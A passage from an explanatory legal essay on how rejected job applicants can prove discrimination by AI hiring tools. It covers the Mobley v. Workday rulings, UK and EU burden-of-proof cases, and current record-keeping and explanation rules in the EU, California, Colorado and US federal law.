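As of early December 2026, no court is known to have ruled on a same-decision defence for a model. The court in *Mobley*, the leading American case about hiring software, has not addressed the question because it dismissed the intentional discrimination claims in 2024.

Mobley argued that Workday was liable as an employment agency, as an agent of the employers or as an indirect employer. In the *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Motion to Dismiss* (2024), Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California rejected the employment agency theory because Workday did not find candidates for employers. She accepted the agent theory because, on Mobley's account, employers had handed over part of their hiring to Workday's tools, so she did not need to decide the indirect employer theory. Selling ordinary software would not make a company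 an agent. If an employer used a spreadsheet to filter out everyone over 40, the company that sold the spreadsheet would have taken no part in choosing whom to hire.

Lin tested Workday's position with a hypothetical in which a vendor deliberately builds a tool that screens out graduates of historically Black colleges, and the employers who use it don't know. Workday's lawyer acknowledged that an employer could be sued for intentional discrimination only if it knew what was happening. Lin reasoned that if vendors were not liable either, nobody would be.

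But Mobley could not show that his own case was like that. Lin accepted that the tools could have inferred his race and age from his degree from Morehouse, a historically Black college, and his graduation in 1995. However, he had alleged only that Workday knew about the tools' unequal effects, and under Ninth Circuit precedent such knowledge alone does not amount to intent. She dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination but said he could ask to restore them if evidence he obtained from Workday revealed intent.

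This is hard on plaintiffs, who have to describe a vendor's intentions before seeing its records. Mobley could still seek evidence, though, because his disparate-impact claims survived. Later rulings have mostly concerned those claims and who can be liable.

In May 2025 Lin provisionally allowed the age claim to proceed as a collective action, which lets other people join. The group covers applicants aged 40 and over whom Workday's system had declined to recommend since September 2020. Workday objected that employers used its tools differently and that applicants had different qualifications. In the *Order Granting Preliminary Collective Certification* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2025), Lin replied that they all shared one question: whether the system disadvantaged older people. All the applicants in the group had allegedly had to "compete on unequal footing".

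That is the kind of injury the Supreme Court recognised in *Lesage* and *Babb*, and it does not depend on who would have got a job. The individual results could still matter later. One of Workday's tools grades how well an applicant's skills match the job, from "strong" to "low". A rerun might show that a woman of 60 would have got a better grade, but it would not show what each employer would have done with it. Workday can also ask Lin to break up the group after the parties have gathered more evidence.

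Three rulings in 2026 kept the case going:

- **6 March:** Lin held that job applicants, and not just existing employees, can bring disparate-impact claims under the ADEA. Two federal appeals courts have held the opposite, as Workday had pointed out, according to HR Dive.
- **22 June:** She let claims under California law proceed, because the plaintiffs alleged that Workday designs and runs its tools from its California headquarters. Under that law a vendor is directly liable for its own part in hiring, whether or not its customer is liable too (Maatman and colleagues, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*). She struck out a new theory that Workday was liable because it used the same tools on its own applicants, since the plaintiffs had not had permission to add it.
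- **6 July:** She refused to let Workday appeal the age ruling before the case ends (Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*).

Workday told HR Dive that its customers "maintain full control of their hiring processes". That position could make a same-decision defence harder for a vendor to prove. The vendor can show what its model would have recommended, but if customers really do decide for themselves, only they can show what they would have done with a different recommendation.

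### Moving the burden earlier

British and EU law shift the burden of proof earlier than the 1991 Act does, while the court is still deciding whether the protected attribute played any part. Under section 136 of Britain's Equality Act 2010, the claimant first proves facts from which a court could infer discrimination if it heard no other explanation. The court must then find that the employer discriminated unless the employer proves that it did not. Proving that it would have made the same decision anyway is not enough, because the employer must show that the attribute had no significant influence on the decision.

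The claimant still has to get past the first stage. In *Royal Mail v Efobi* (2021), a postman who had applied unsuccessfully for more than 30 jobs at the company claimed race discrimination. Royal Mail did not call the people who had rejected him as witnesses. The UK Supreme Court held that he had to prove the initial facts, and that the tribunal did not have to hold their absence against the company. An applicant who knows only that a model rejected her would face the same difficulty.

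The EU's equality directives use a similar two-stage rule, and the Court of Justice has been more willing to count secrecy against an employer. In *Danfoss* (1989), a Danish company paid individual supplements under a system its staff could not understand, and women earned 6.85% less than men on average. The Court held that when a pay system totally lacks transparency and women earn less on average, the employer must prove that the system does not discriminate. A hiring model can be just as opaque, but *Danfoss* also required a gap across a relatively large number of workers, and a rejected applicant rarely knows how other applicants scored.

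In *Meister* (2012), Galina Meister, a Russian-born engineer, twice applied for a software job in Germany. The company rejected her both times without an interview and would not tell her anything about the person it hired. The Court held that she had no right to see the successful candidate's file, but that a complete refusal to disclose information could help to establish a presumption of discrimination. By the same reasoning, an operator's refusal to disclose anything about its model could count against it, although the refusal will not necessarily shift the burden of proof by itself.

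In 2022 the European Commission proposed going further for AI. Its proposal would have let courts order companies to disclose evidence about high-risk AI systems, and presume that a company that refused had breached its duty of care. The Commission withdrew the proposal in 2025.

### Records, tests and explanations

Other rules leave the burden where it is but give the applicant more evidence. The table shows where they stand in December 2026.

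| Rule | What it gives the applicant | In force? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data-protection law | An explanation of some fully automated decisions | Yes |
| EU AI Act, duties for hiring systems | Logs, human oversight and documentation | Postponed from August 2026 to December 2027 |
| US federal record-keeping rules | Application records for at least a year | Yes |
| California's employment rules | Records for four years, and a reason for employers to test | Since October 2025 |
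| Colorado's AI law | Notice, an explanation and human review | From 1 January 2027 |

European data-protection law comes closest to giving an applicant a counterfactual for her own case. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), a phone company refused a woman a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court of Justice held that she was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used her data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. It suggested that telling her how far different data would have changed the result might suffice. If the company claims a trade secret, it must give the information to a regulator or court, which decides how much she can see.

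If sex is one of the inputs, such an explanation could amount to an attribute-swap test. The right covers only decisions that a computer makes alone, though the Court held in the *SCHUFA* case (2023) that a score can be such a decision when a lender relies heavily on it. An employer whose recruiters make their own decisions, without relying heavily on the score, would fall outside that rule.

The AI Act will require operators of hiring systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months. That is short for a case that may take years, so a claimant would have to act quickly. The Act also provides a right to an explanation of decisions based on high-risk systems, but it is uncertain how much this helps before the hiring duties start.

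American federal rules require private employers to keep application records for a year. Once someone files a charge with the EEOC, the employer must keep all relevant records until the case ends. Regulators wrote these rules for paper files, and the rules don't clearly require an employer to save a version of a model.

Colorado passed a broad law on AI discrimination in 2024 but replaced it in 2026 before it took effect. The new law will require companies that use automated systems for important decisions such as hiring to tell people they are doing so, explain an unfavourable result and offer a human review. Only the state's attorney general will be able to enforce it, so a rejected applicant cannot sue under it. She could still use the explanation in a discrimination lawsuit, where the ordinary burdens of proof would apply.

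California's rules fit the same-decision defence better than any other American ones. Under them, evidence of bias testing, or the lack of it, is relevant to a discrimination claim and to any defence, including how recent and thorough the tests were and what the employer did about the results. Employers in California must also prove a same decision under *Harris*, so they have good reason to test early and disclose the results. The four-year retention rule covers data used to develop an automated system and data that goes into or comes out of it. It does not clearly cover the model itself, so an employer could keep every application and score for four years and still be unable to rerun the decision.
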